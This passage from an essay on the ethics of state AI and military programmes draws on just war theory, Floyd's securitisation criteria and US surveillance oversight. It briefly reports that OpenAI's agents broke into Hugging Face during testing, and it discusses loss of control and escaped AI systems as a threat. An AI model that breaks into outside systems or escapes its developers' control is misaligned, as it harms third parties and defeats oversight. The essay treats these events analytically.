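Forge's argument is weakest between its second step and its last. The second step concerns whether a weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but the conclusion relies on the impossibility of guaranteeing that every use will be just. A design without that guarantee could still prevent far more harm than it caused, as the T-34 may have done. Forge can answer that the designer had no way of knowing this. Mikhail Koshkin, who led the T-34's design, died nine months before Germany invaded, so he could not foresee the tank's best or worst uses.

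That answer works only if doubt always counts against the designer. Forge thinks it does, because in his view people are to blame for harm they help to cause but not for harm they fail to prevent. A government can't easily adopt that view, because protecting people from harm is a large part of its job.

### Galliott's reply

Jai Galliott, an ethicist who has worked for several armed forces, thinks people with the skill and resources to make weapons safer have a duty to do so, because less reputable designers will do the work if careful ones withdraw. He suggests that an autonomous weapon could recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort an attack, or carry a list of hospitals and schools it must not hit. He also argues that a ban would stop states from using autonomous weapons to defend themselves against other autonomous weapons.

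Forge replies that if everyone obeyed the ban, there would be no such weapons to defend against. This is true, but it doesn't help a state whose rival ignores the ban. Galliott's safeguards have a similar weakness. They protect civilians only from armed forces that want to spare them, because a rival that copies the weapon can delete the list of hospitals.

Galliott also argues that Forge's reasoning would prohibit far too much. Cars kill people too, and society regulates their design and their drivers instead of banning them. Forge answers by distinguishing an artefact's primary purpose, which is what the designer made it to do, from its secondary uses, which the designer doesn't have to answer for. A truck's primary purpose is to haul goods, and running people over is a secondary use. He claims that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

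Part of Galliott's case is that states need people to carry out what the public has sanctioned, and that politicians bear the blame if the public never endorsed a technology. This gives an engineer some justification for working on a programme that a legislature has debated and approved, but much less for working on a secret one, which the public has had no chance to endorse.

### The standing power to wage war

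Ned Dobos raises a wider doubt in *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020). He accepts that some wars are just, but questions whether states should maintain permanent armed forces to fight them. Fabre, in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, identifies five harms in his case besides the money:

- training suppresses soldiers' natural horror of killing;
- the armed forces may stage a coup;
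- foreign powers may attack first because they fear an attack;
- leaders may use the forces in unjust wars;
- military values may spread into civilian life.

Fabre defends armed forces as a way to protect people's basic rights. She imagines a man who sees a child drowning but can't swim. He has no duty to attempt the rescue. But if he could have foreseen the situation and easily learned to swim, he was wrong not to learn. Likewise, if a state can foresee that it will have a duty to protect people from armed attack, it has a duty to prepare now. Fabre calls this a prospective duty, a term she takes from the philosopher Chiara Cordelli.

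The duty lapses if its burdens are excessive, so the dispute with Dobos is largely about those burdens. Fabre thinks states can reduce several of them, such as by recruiting only volunteers and by helping soldiers recover their aversion to killing when they leave. She concedes that a coup-prone country has a much weaker case for an army. Dobos also argues that even well-meaning leaders overestimate their chances of winning and their ability to limit casualties, and Fabre agrees with him that any war a state is tempted to fight is probably unjust in some way. She also thinks it is worse to expose people to wrongful harm than to leave others unprotected, so a state should disarm if the risks were equal. But she replies that they are often unequal, because armed forces may protect many more people than they wrongly endanger.

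This argument supports a good deal of state work on AI. A government that expects criminals to attack hospitals with AI tools has a duty to build defences beforehand, and most taxpayers could accept the cost. Preparing to deter a hostile state could also qualify. But Fabre also holds that a state may not prepare in ways that impose on third parties burdens they can't reasonably be expected to bear, and a training run that might end in a loss of control puts the whole world at risk.

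Her answer to Dobos about foreign attack also does not apply well to AI. She thinks the risk that an army will provoke an attack is fairly low for stable democracies and powerful authoritarian states. That may be true of an ordinary army, which leaves a nuclear-armed rival able to defend itself. A project to gain a decisive strategic advantage would threaten to take that ability away, which is why Katzke and Futerman expect it to provoke a strike.

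### Principles of just preparation

The philosopher Harry van der Linden asks how a state should prepare so that it will start, fight and end only just wars. According to Wertheimer's *Jus Ante Bellum*, his first principle is that a state's basic defence structure should fit the purpose of using force only for a just cause. For van der Linden, the only just cause is protecting people from massive human rights violations by large-scale armed violence. His fifth principle requires a state to balance security against other values, such as health and education. His sixth requires a competent authority with the right intention to decide whether the state has met the others.

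*Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (van der Linden, 2010) concluded that the United States failed all six principles. *Barack Obama, Resort to Force, and U.S. Military Hegemony* (van der Linden, 2009) had set out five and argued that a policy of keeping American military dominance would violate every one. This means that a state that wants enough AI to defend its people could meet the first principle, but one that seeks lasting dominance is preparing for much more than protection.

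The philosopher Roger Wertheimer doubts that such principles belong in just war theory. He thinks the theory's rules should be ones that most states might eventually accept and let others enforce. No international court could sensibly decide whether a country spends too much on missiles and too little on schools. Van der Linden seems to agree, because the competent authority in his sixth principle is the country's own legislature. Wertheimer's objection therefore doesn't stop a parliament from using the principles when it votes on an AI budget, even if they could never bind a foreign government.

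Wertheimer also shows how a duty to prepare can go wrong. At a conference in 2010, the lawyer Steven Haines proposed that, since a state may go to war only with a reasonable prospect of success, it must prepare well enough to have one. But success depends on what the enemy has. If two rivals both accept this duty, each must keep ahead of the other, so morality would require a permanent arms race. Fabre's version avoids this result because it doesn't require preparations that impose excessive burdens. If an AI ministry cited the duty to prepare without this limit, its argument would have the same problem as Haines's.

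### Two duties for AI-enabled weapons

The most developed account of just preparation for AI is Regan and Davidovic's *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023). They discuss weapons that use AI in targeting, whether to recognise objects, identify targets or advise the person who decides to fire. They agree with Fabre that armed forces can be justified, and think a state may invest in such weapons to protect its population, but they are concerned about how it does so.

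AI weapons carry special risks. They may fail in conditions they were not built for, often without the operator noticing, and their recommendations may come without an explanation. In a crisis, an adversary might not know whether a person or a machine had chosen a hostile move, and might assume the worst.

The first duty is to test a weapon rigorously, and to review whether it can comply with international law, before deploying it. Verification checks whether the weapon meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification serves the user's goals. A detector that identifies 95% of tanks, as its specification requires, could still be unfit for a battlefield full of farm tractors if it mistakes them for tanks. Regan and Davidovic want the armed forces to repeat some tests whenever a weapon moves to a new environment, and to compare it with a human or a simpler tool doing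 the same job. They also favour releasing its functions gradually, much as hospitals give junior doctors more independence over time. Nobody can test every situation, so designers should also ensure that the weapon causes no harm when it fails.

The second duty is to develop these weapons in ways that minimise the risk of a security dilemma. One state's careful testing does not make the world safe if its conduct frightens a rival into skipping tests and deploying early. AI makes this more likely because outsiders can't see what software a weapon runs, any assessment of a rival soon goes out of date, and many planners believe that acting at machine speed gives a decisive advantage.

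Regan and Davidovic therefore tell states not to claim that their systems give them an unprecedented, decisive military advantage, or to declare that an AI arms race is under way. In a summary of their position on EuroISME's page for a military ethics webinar, *JUS ANTE BELLUM* (2022), the duty also covers what a state says about its competitors' AI. An American official who exaggerates Chinese progress to win a bigger budget could therefore breach it.

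Regan and Davidovic also propose confidence-building measures, which are exchanges meant to reduce suspicion. States could commit publicly to testing, agree on definitions, explain how to shut a system down safely, and eventually allow some inspection. They could also promise to keep AI out of their nuclear weapon systems. Advice on safety may help a rival field better weapons, and Regan and Davidovic leave each state to weigh that danger against the danger of a rival fielding unreliable ones.

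### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Regan and Davidovic said little about general-purpose AI. In a footnote, they accepted that rivals may find it threatening and that its governance matters for the security dilemma, but they thought AI made for weapons might raise further concerns. Two years later, the Pentagon was using Claude, a general-purpose model also used to write software and answer letters.

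The duty to test also applies to general-purpose models, but it has to start earlier. A targeting system is mainly dangerous once soldiers have it, whereas a general-purpose model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer therefore has to contain the model and check it for dangerous abilities during training, well before any military customer sees it.

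A general-purpose model also has no single specification or battlefield to test it against. The armed forces would have to test it separately for each job and repeat those tests whenever the supplier updated it, since one update could change how it behaved in intelligence work, logistics and targeting at once. Legal review is harder to adapt, because the model is not a weapon when it leaves the laboratory. Lawyers can only review the uses that the armed forces choose for it, so somebody has to tell them when a program bought to summarise reports is first used to recommend targets.

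The duty not to provoke rivals becomes more important when one model serves both a hospital and an air force, because a foreign planner can't treat a civilian release as harmless. Weapons-specific AI may even be less alarming, since a better tank detector has a limited use, while a better general model might improve everything a rival's armed forces do. A government therefore has to consider how foreigners will interpret its industrial and scientific programmes as well as its defence budget.

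Some of the confidence-building measures work less well. Regan and Davidovic suggest letting outsiders watch a system operate without showing them its algorithms. That might be safe for a targeting system, but competitors can train their own models on a general-purpose model's answers. Proof that something is possible also helps those who want to copy it. The most valuable secret of the Manhattan Project, that an atomic bomb would work, became public at Hiroshima. States can more safely exchange test methods, incident reports and ways to shut a system down than give each other access to their best models.

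Forge's distinction exempts general-purpose AI from his prohibition because killing is not its primary purpose. An engineer who adapts a model to select targets is doing weapons research, but one who improves its grasp of chemistry may not be. Forge's concern about designs that outlast the circumstances used to justify them applies even more strongly to a model than to a tank. The tanks that Hungary's rebels faced had to be built in a factory, but a thief can copy model weights in hours and then remove the safeguards. Before a state trains a powerful model, even someone who rejects Forge's ban has reason to ask who else might obtain it.

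### Official language in 2025 and 2026

If the second duty covers general-purpose AI, American officials have breached it repeatedly. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and in the introduction Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The order launching the Genesis Mission that November also opened by describing a race for dominance.

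Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 concerns military AI, so it falls within the duty as Regan and Davidovic wrote it. In it, Hegseth treats military AI as a race in which speed wins, and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. Regan and Davidovic had cited the department's ethical principles of 2020 as a signal to other states that they could take the time to test carefully. The memorandum gives those states a reason to stop believing that signal.

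Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first is a milder breach. He implied a race that only one country can win, but he did not claim an overwhelming advantage. Xi Jinping also used competitive language in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology to seize the initiative in AI and gain a competitive edge. Many governments say this about many industries, and it is closer to ordinary economic rivalry than "unchallenged" dominance is. The voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits is closer to the public commitment that Regan and Davidovic recommend.

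Foreign planners read official strategies, as China's 2017 plan showed, and a rival unsure of a state's intentions will look for evidence in what its leaders say. Words may matter less when satellites can count data centres, and a government that stopped talking about dominance while still seeking it would reassure nobody for long.

Officials also owe their citizens an honest account of why they want money and powers, so they can't keep quiet about threats. But they can describe a threat without announcing a race. A minister could tell parliament that foreign hackers had tried to steal a company's model weights, explain what the hackers might do with them, and ask for funds to protect them. None of this would give Beijing a reason to skip its own safety tests.

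## Just securitisation theory

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, has devised a general test for when exceptional security measures are justified. She takes its structure from just war thinking but applies it to measures against any threat, including diseases and floods. A minister who tells parliament about an attempted theft of model weights and asks for money to prevent another is taking part in ordinary politics. If she also says the country will not survive unless she can detain foreign engineers without trial, she is asking for an exceptional measure that only a grave threat could justify.

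### The Copenhagen School

Floyd began with the theory of securitisation that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out in *Security*. In their account, a state can ignore an issue, handle it through ordinary politics, or securitise it. An official who declares a threat to survival makes only a "securitising move", which fails if the audience rejects it. The school calls the thing under threat the referent object.

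The school leaves aside whether a threat is real, but its members worry that powerful people can use claims of urgent danger to escape democratic control (Rataj, 2022, *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*). Other things being equal, they prefer desecuritisation, which means returning an issue to ordinary politics. The political theorist Claudia Aradau goes further and holds that security politics always excludes someone and damages democracy.

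In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, Floyd (2019) calls the school analytically strong but normatively weak. A general preference for ordinary politics is little help to a government facing a real threat. Wæver had defended this preference as a way to make officials answer "why do you call this a security issue?" Floyd replies that most officials would sincerely answer that the threat is real, and that the school cannot show when they are wrong. For example, it can explain how a government won support for sealing off a city, but its explanation would be the same whether or not the city had a plague.

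### The eleven criteria

Floyd's theory covers only measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, mainly because of the harm or violence they risk. She set out its criteria in *The Morality of Security* (2019) and restated them in *Symposium introduction* for a 2022 discussion of the book.

| Stage | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective existential threat exists: a danger likely enough to destroy the referent object or its essential character |
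| Starting | Just referent | The referent object is morally worth protecting because it meets basic human needs; human beings qualify automatically |
| Starting | Right intention | Those who securitise sincerely mean to protect the referent object they named |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitisation has better prospects than less harmful alternatives |
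| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that prompted them |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures work, cause as little overall harm as possible, and harm the referent object less than abandoning them would |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect certain human rights |
| Ending | Timing | Justified measures end once the threat is gone; unjustified ones end immediately |
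| Ending | Action | The government ideally announces the end, and stops both the measures and the language of security |
| Ending | Long-term aim | The government repairs the damage, so that the emergency does not return |

Some of these criteria are stricter than they look. A state that starves its own people or attacks its neighbours might face a real threat to its existence, but it fails the second criterion, so it may not use exceptional measures to save itself. Under the fourth, the only benefit that counts is protection from the threat named in the first. A government that took over a company to protect the country from a rival's weapons could not count new jobs as a benefit.

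Other criteria are looser. A threat can be existential without endangering anyone's life. For example, a foreign power that abolished a country's elections would destroy the essential character of its political order. An "objective" threat exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, but Floyd does not require a government to be certain. It may act on the available evidence, and it has an excuse if good evidence turns out to be misleading.

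A government that meets the five starting criteria may adopt security measures, but it may still prefer ordinary politics. It must end the measures once the threat has gone, because nothing can then justify them. However, it may keep them until it has neutralised "related new" threats as well as the original one. In a technological rivalry, officials could prolong the measures by describing each new foreign model as a related threat.

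### Why authority and last resort are missing

Just war theorists usually require a legitimate authority to make the decision to go to war. Floyd leaves out this requirement because she follows the Copenhagen School's view that groups other than states can securitise. Her examples include the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which confronts whaling ships. Some just war theorists accept a non-state group if it represents the people it fights for, but Floyd thinks the second and third criteria already guard against people who securitise for their own benefit.

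Floyd's just securitisation theory guards against selfishness, but it doesn't settle who has the right to decide. Even if it shows that a measure is morally permissible, the state needs a separate argument for its right to impose it.

She leaves out last resort, the requirement that less harmful means have failed or would fail, because she thinks it concerns when a government is obliged to securitise rather than when it is permitted to. For permission, a government needs only good evidence that securitisation is the best option, which the fifth criterion already requires. If a new disease is spreading and the evidence suggests that a quarantine will work better than voluntary advice, the government may impose the quarantine without waiting for the advice to fail.

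### When permission becomes obligation

In her 2019 article, Floyd compared three readings of last resort:

- **Literal:** the government has exhausted every alternative. This can almost never happen, since it could always hold another round of talks, so securitisation would never be obligatory.
- **Moderate:** the government has tried the plausible, less harmful alternatives at least once, and they have failed.
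- **Weak:** the government expects securitisation to work best. This is quick to satisfy, but it is really a test of the best option.

Floyd chose the moderate reading, though she admitted that waiting for alternatives to fail could delay the best response. *The Duty to Secure* (2024) bases a theory of obligation on that reading. In the chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, she argues that securitisation becomes a duty when there is a "must cause", made up of just cause, right intention, proportionality and last resort. The government may skip an alternative if it already has enough evidence that the alternative would fail. For example, a state under attack from ballistic missiles doesn't have to try diplomacy before it shoots them down.

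Many philosophers would deny that securitisation can be permissible without also being a duty. If securitisation is the best way to save people, and the burden is bearable, it seems wrong not to do it. Helen Frowe holds a similar view about rescues. In her example, a passer-by can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Frowe thinks the passer-by must divert it unless doing so would cause the passer-by very serious psychological harm. Floyd replies that the passer-by has no other way to save the five, so the case already meets the last-resort condition.

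Floyd's own defence of the gap begins with the value of moral choice. A nurse who works twelve hours instead of eight, so that a colleague can attend a funeral, does something good that she had no duty to do. Floyd thinks morality should leave room for such acts, and that a government with several workable responses should likewise be free to choose. This is much less convincing for governments than for nurses, because ministers hold power on behalf of the people in danger. Those people could fairly ask why a minister's freedom to choose should count for more than their best chance of safety.

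Floyd's argument from evidence is better. Forecasts that emergency measures will work best are often wrong, and a government learns more from seeing sanctions fail than from predicting that they will. Trying alternatives may also reduce the threat. In her example, a state judges securitisation the best option in ten cases but has the resources for only five. If it tries milder measures first, some of the ten may no longer need securitisation, and the state will know better which ones still do.

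Even then the duty is not absolute, because an excessive burden on the state can override it. Floyd also accepts that her theory needs agreement on what counts as an alternative and how long a government has to try it. Without that agreement, one minister could declare that negotiation had failed after a single diplomatic note, while another could keep negotiating for ten years. *The Duty to Secure* (2024) ends by describing obligatory securitisation as "a necessary evil" and urging leaders to focus on removing the sources of insecurity.

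*The duty to secure and the Just war* (Brown, 2025, *Journal of International Political Theory*) praises Floyd's originality but argues that the analytical form of just war theory she uses limits how far her ideas apply. Analytical philosophers work out principles from simplified cases, and Floyd deliberately uses stylised threats in her chapter on obligation. Such cases tend to leave out who bears the burden. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government let police search homes without a judge's warrant, and the searches fell mainly on Muslims. A proportionality test that compares total good with total harm can approve such a policy even if one minority suffers nearly all the harm. Floyd's discrimination criterion would protect some of that minority's rights, but it does not require a government to distribute the burden fairly.

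### Public acceptance and alarm

The criminologist Ian Loader, one of four critics in the 2022 discussion, was surprised that Floyd does not require public acceptance of the measures. On his reading, she expects the requirement to meet basic human needs to serve the same purpose. That answer has some merit, because autonomy is one of those needs. But a government could keep its people healthy and largely free while imposing an emergency measure that most of them rejected, and the starting criteria would not count their rejection against the measure.

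Loader also doubts that anyone would apply the test when it mattered. He compares securitisation with moral panic, in which a frightened society overreacts to some group or crime. People in a panic don't think they are panicking, and governments often deny they are securitising an issue while they do it. They also insist there is no time to lose, whereas Floyd's criteria require them to gather evidence and compare possible outcomes.

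Floyd answers that securitisation is usually more deliberate than panic and often leaves time for thought. In Britain, the legal lockdown began a fortnight after Boris Johnson first asked people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home. She also points out that governments abuse just war principles but still feel obliged to justify their wars in those terms, which gives critics a standard to hold them to. She hopes journalists and citizens can use her criteria in the same way.

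Loader's objection about time is weak for AI, because a central project would take years to build and its planners could spend a few weeks on the ethics. His point about denial is more serious. In 2026 the Trump administration called second place a grave danger but said it needed no exceptional measures, so its officials could reply that a test for exceptional measures didn't apply to them.

### Exceptional measures that become normal

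The legal scholar Fiona de Londras objects that some of the most important security measures are not exceptional in Floyd's sense. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. It required every member state to make financing terrorism a crime, and it set up a committee to monitor compliance. Nearly all members reported to the committee within a few months. Later resolutions required states to collect airline passengers' data and build biometric databases. The Council designed these measures as permanent changes to ordinary law, and a growing number of UN offices now depend on them.

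De Londras thinks this leaves Floyd with two bad options. She can say that the UN's counterterrorism campaign was never securitisation, although it began with a declared threat and restricted people's rights around the world. Or she can accept that it was securitisation of a kind she can't judge with her theory. De Londras also doubts that anyone could now undo it, which would mean the duty to end such measures has no practical effect.

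Floyd largely concedes, explaining that she began with the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify. She doubts that one theory could cover both these and milder, lasting controls, and suggests that a theory for lasting controls would have to give more weight to fair procedure and public consent. She thinks ending the counterterrorism campaign would be difficult but possible, perhaps by moving the institutions on to another real threat, though she questions whether that would be morally justifiable.

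This is the most damaging objection to applying the theory to AI. Governments have so far built their AI programmes mainly from contracts, reporting rules and new offices, none of which looks like an emergency measure. A state could acquire great power over AI developers this way without taking the single dramatic step that Floyd's test is designed to judge.

### Hopeless resistance and ordinary harm

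The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale applies the criteria to Black Lives Matter, the American protest movement. She argues that white supremacy in policing and health care threatens Black Americans' basic needs seriously enough to count as an existential threat. The movement might therefore have a just reason for sabotage or even violence, but she expects such tactics to fail against a powerful state, so they would not meet the fifth criterion. She argues that this criterion would also condemn the failed slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which people now regard as heroic. She would relax or drop it for groups resisting an unjust state.

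Floyd replies that Wolfendale has misread the criterion, which compares securitisation with the alternatives. Even a small chance of success is enough if every alternative has a smaller one. An uprising with a small chance of success can therefore meet the criterion, but a hopeless one cannot, because its prospects are no better than those of doing nothing. For hopeless cases, Floyd borrows the philosopher Daniel Statman's idea that resistance can succeed in affirming the victims' honour. But under the criterion, success is judged against the threat, and affirming honour does not remove the threat, so Wolfendale's objection still holds for these cases.

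A relative test can also let a state justify a plan that will probably fail. A government could meet the fifth criterion with a plan that had a 5% chance of working if it thought the alternatives had only a 4% chance. The main protection against a reckless plan would then be the proportionality criterion, which weighs the plan's expected harm against its small chance of doing good.

The security studies scholar Paul Roe argues that Floyd's definition is too narrow, because security policy can also manage a threat or transform the relationship that produces it. During a wave of burglaries, for example, the police can arrest the burglars, householders can fit alarms, or the town can open youth centres that help young people find work. Roe also argues that the definition does not separate securitisation from ordinary politics, since a parliament can pass a violent and harmful law after a long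 and open debate.

Floyd thinks the two complaints can't both be true, but a definition can be too narrow and too broad at once. Defining "bird" as "animal that flies" leaves out penguins and lets in bats. Her stronger reply is that a harmful law is not securitisation unless someone has presented its subject as a threat to survival, so she can tell merely harmful laws from securitisation even if parliament debated both.

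### Knowing a rival's intentions

Rataj accepts for the sake of argument that real threats exist, and asks how a government could recognise one. When the threat is another actor's hostility, Floyd looks at that actor's intentions and capabilities, and proposes to judge intentions by comparing what the actor says with what it does. Rataj objects that in a security dilemma a frightened state may talk aggressively, buy weapons and expand its influence, just as an aggressor would. Jervis suggested that true aggressors are willing to make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand, but states don't always understand how dangerous their own policies are.

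Capabilities are hard to measure too. Floyd wrote that Al-Qaeda remained an existential threat to people in the West as long as it could recruit, since its weapon was the suicide bomber. Rataj asks how many recruits it would need to pose such a threat, and whether one would be enough. Historians who study intentions in past wars also rely on records that nobody could see at the time, so their methods don't help a government that must decide now.

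Floyd answers that a government can only go by the evidence it has. Rataj finds this logical but incomplete, because it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough or who should judge it. She would rather study how officials persuade their audiences, and who has the power to accept or reject their claims. Such a study might expose a dishonest campaign, but it would not help an honest government decide whether to act. Uncertainty about a rival also affects a decision to do nothing, so a government can't avoid estimating the threat. Of Rataj's questions, Floyd most needs to answer who should judge the evidence, because the officials who want the powers usually hold the intelligence.

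### Is the threat AI or the rival?

If a government wants to seize private laboratories or sabotage foreign data centres because a rival's AI is supposedly an existential threat, it has to show that the rival could use its lead to destroy the country or its political order, and intends to. It can't just show that the rival is ahead, because being second is not in itself an existential threat.

To assess a rival's capability, Floyd suggests looking at troops, weapons, budgets, population and the power to mobilise, none of which reveals much about AI. Investigators would need to know the rival's stock of chips, its electricity supply and the results of its internal tests. They would also need evidence that its systems could do something decisive, such as tracking every missile submarine. A high score on a public benchmark would not show this.

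Evidence of intention might include orders to prepare an AI-assisted first strike, or plans to use a lead in AI to dictate another country's government. Speeches about seizing the initiative are much weaker evidence. Rataj suggests asking what else the rival could have done and which opportunities it passed up. Refusing a fair offer of mutual inspection and skipping safety tests to save a few months would count against the rival, though fear of spies and of losing the race could explain the same conduct.

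Floyd's criterion requires a "sufficiently high probability" but gives no figure. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a rival is trying to build superintelligence, a 40% chance that it succeeds if it tries, a 30% chance that success would let it overcome nuclear deterrence, and a 50% chance that it would then subjugate other countries. The probability of subjugation is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. Proof that the rival was trying would raise this to 6%, while proof that success would let it overcome nuclear deterrence would raise it to 10%. On these numbers, spies should put more effort into finding out what the system could do than whether the project exists.

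The 3% figure is certainly enough to justify protecting laboratories and talking to the rival. A defender could say that it also justifies stronger measures because the loss would be so great, but the size of the possible loss already counts in the proportionality criterion. If it also lowered the standard of evidence, a government could justify almost any measure by imagining a bad enough outcome.

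The danger may instead be that people lose control of an AI system. Floyd distinguishes intended threats from those that people cause unintentionally, either because they don't realise what they are doing or because they neglect a danger they could foresee. A developer that ignored warnings about its system would be guilty of neglect. Someone who regards the system as an agent might call the threat intended, but the developer would be no less responsible.

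Evidence about loss of control comes from safety tests and incidents, and has little to do with the rival's intentions. An American company's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is a reason to inspect American laboratories, not evidence that China plans to dominate anyone. A minister who says that AI could kill everyone, and that the country must therefore build it first, is using evidence about loss of control to justify a response to a different threat, domination by a rival.

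The threat from a rival and the threat of losing control of AI can require opposite responses. Faster development at home might help against the rival, but faster development anywhere increases the danger of losing control. The rival is also a possible partner in preventing loss of control, because an escaped system would threaten it too. A government may face both threats at once, but it needs separate evidence for each.

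A government also needs to specify the threat so that others can tell when its powers should end. Powers taken against a hostile rival should lapse if inspectors confirm the rival has given up its project. Powers taken against loss of control of AI should last until developers can show that their systems are contained, whatever the rival does. If a government says only that "AI" threatens the nation, officials can switch from one danger to the other whenever someone asks them to give up the powers.

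## Tests used for surveillance, missile defence and pathogen research

Floyd wrote her criteria for exceptional measures of every kind, but no government has to apply them. Officials in surveillance, missile defence and research on dangerous pathogens have faced more specific tests. Unlike Floyd's theory, these tests also cover lasting programmes that a government sets up through ordinary laws and budgets. Some of the tests ended or reshaped a programme, while officials ignored or abandoned others.

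### Does it work, and is it lawful?

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies bought or proposed many systems that searched personal data for signs of terrorism. A committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, set out a test for these systems in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The test is whether a system is effective, or likely to be, and whether it complies with the law and reflects society's values, especially on civil liberties.

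An agency has to state a system's precise purpose before it can measure whether the system works. It should then test the system in the laboratory and in the field, on realistic amounts of data, and let experts try to defeat it. It should also compare the system with less intrusive alternatives. No agency or vendor should do all the testing on a system it is promoting. The committee added that a method can work and still be unacceptable. Grounding every aeroplane would stop bombings in flight, but it would also stop millions of innocent people from travelling.

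On law and values, the committee wanted agencies to use as little personal data as possible, keep a tamper-resistant record of who had looked at it, and measure how often a system flagged the wrong people. Even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than terrorists. If a system is 99% accurate and searches 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are terrorists, it flags 2,970 terrorists and about 3 million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a terrorist. The National Research Council concluded that data mining helps companies catch fraud but is less useful against terrorism, because little is known about which patterns indicate it.

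A senior official, preferably one confirmed by the Senate, would certify in writing that a system met the criteria before the agency bought or used it. A court or other outside body would also have to authorise the use of secretly collected data. Independent auditors would check each system at least once a year.

The committee admitted that the government had largely failed to follow much the same advice from earlier groups, and officials were not obliged to follow it this time either. The committee had found no scientific consensus that behavioural surveillance was ready for use against terrorism, but the Transportation Security Administration was already posting officers in airports to spot terrorists by their behaviour. In 2013 Congress's auditors found that the agency had spent about $900 million on this since 2007 without showing that it worked. The public also could not use the framework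 to judge programmes it did not know about, including the largest, which was still secret.

### The American telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk since late 2001. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The agency kept them for five years. Once one of 22 designated officials found reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search could reach more than a million numbers.

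Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency that Congress created to review counterterrorism measures, then asked much the same two questions as the 2008 committee. Its members could read classified files and question intelligence officials.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that the NSA's programme had no basis in the law the government relied on and had "shown minimal value". That law let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation. It did not authorise the NSA to collect anything, and the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's records before any link to an investigation existed. The board could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made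 a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Leahy (2014), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, noted that a separate review group appointed by the president had also found the programme inessential.

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the majority about the law and about ending the programme. Brand argued against judging a preventive programme only by whether it has already stopped an attack. This is fair for rare events, since a smoke alarm that has never gone off may still be worth having. But the board also looked for smaller benefits, such as new leads, and found that the records mostly duplicated what the FBI already knew. A defender who also discounts that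 finding should explain what evidence would count against the programme.

The board could only advise, but the programme changed. After the board briefed him privately, President Barack Obama cut the searches from three steps to two and required a judge to approve them except in emergencies. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that the law did not authorise the collection. The relevant section was due to expire on 1 June unless Congress acted. On 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November and left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA could still request records of particular suspects' contacts, but it shut down that smaller programme in early 2019. The board later found that the smaller programme had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

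The board is easy to disable. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office days before Snowden's disclosures. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to conduct a new review.

### What a high approval rate shows

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the bulk collection of telephone records in 2006 and then renewed its approval about every 90 days. Congress had created the court in 1978 to decide whether the government could monitor suspected foreign spies and terrorists. Its judges sit in secret and normally hear only from the government. None of them wrote an opinion explaining the legal basis for the programme until August 2013.

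Between 1979 and 2012 the court received nearly 34,000 applications for surveillance and refused about a dozen, or fewer than one in 2,500. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators that the figure left out most of the court's work, because government lawyers changed or withdrew weak applications after questions from the judges or their staff. Over three months in 2013, the court found that it had brought about substantive changes in 24.4% of cases. Walton also pointed out that judges almost never refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps. They turned down five of 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012.

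Later statistics support Walton's point that the number of refusals alone is misleading. In 2017 the court decided 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 unchanged, modified 391, refused 50 in part and 26 in full. The judges changed or refused about 29% of applications, but refused fewer than 2% outright.

Even the better figures cannot show whether the approvals were right, because careful applicants and a lax judge would both produce a high approval rate. To tell them apart, somebody has to check approved applications against the underlying files, as the Justice Department's inspector general did in 2019. He examined four approved applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. He then looked at 29 other applications and found apparent errors or missing files in every one, though the department later judged nearly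 all the errors to be minor. A judge who hears only the government's side has little chance of noticing what it leaves out.

Former judges of the court told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side in cases about individual suspects, but would have made better decisions about whole new programmes if they had heard opposing arguments. The board therefore proposed a panel of outside lawyers for important new questions. In 2015 Congress created a weaker version, in which the judges choose when they want such a lawyer's help.

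### The British tests

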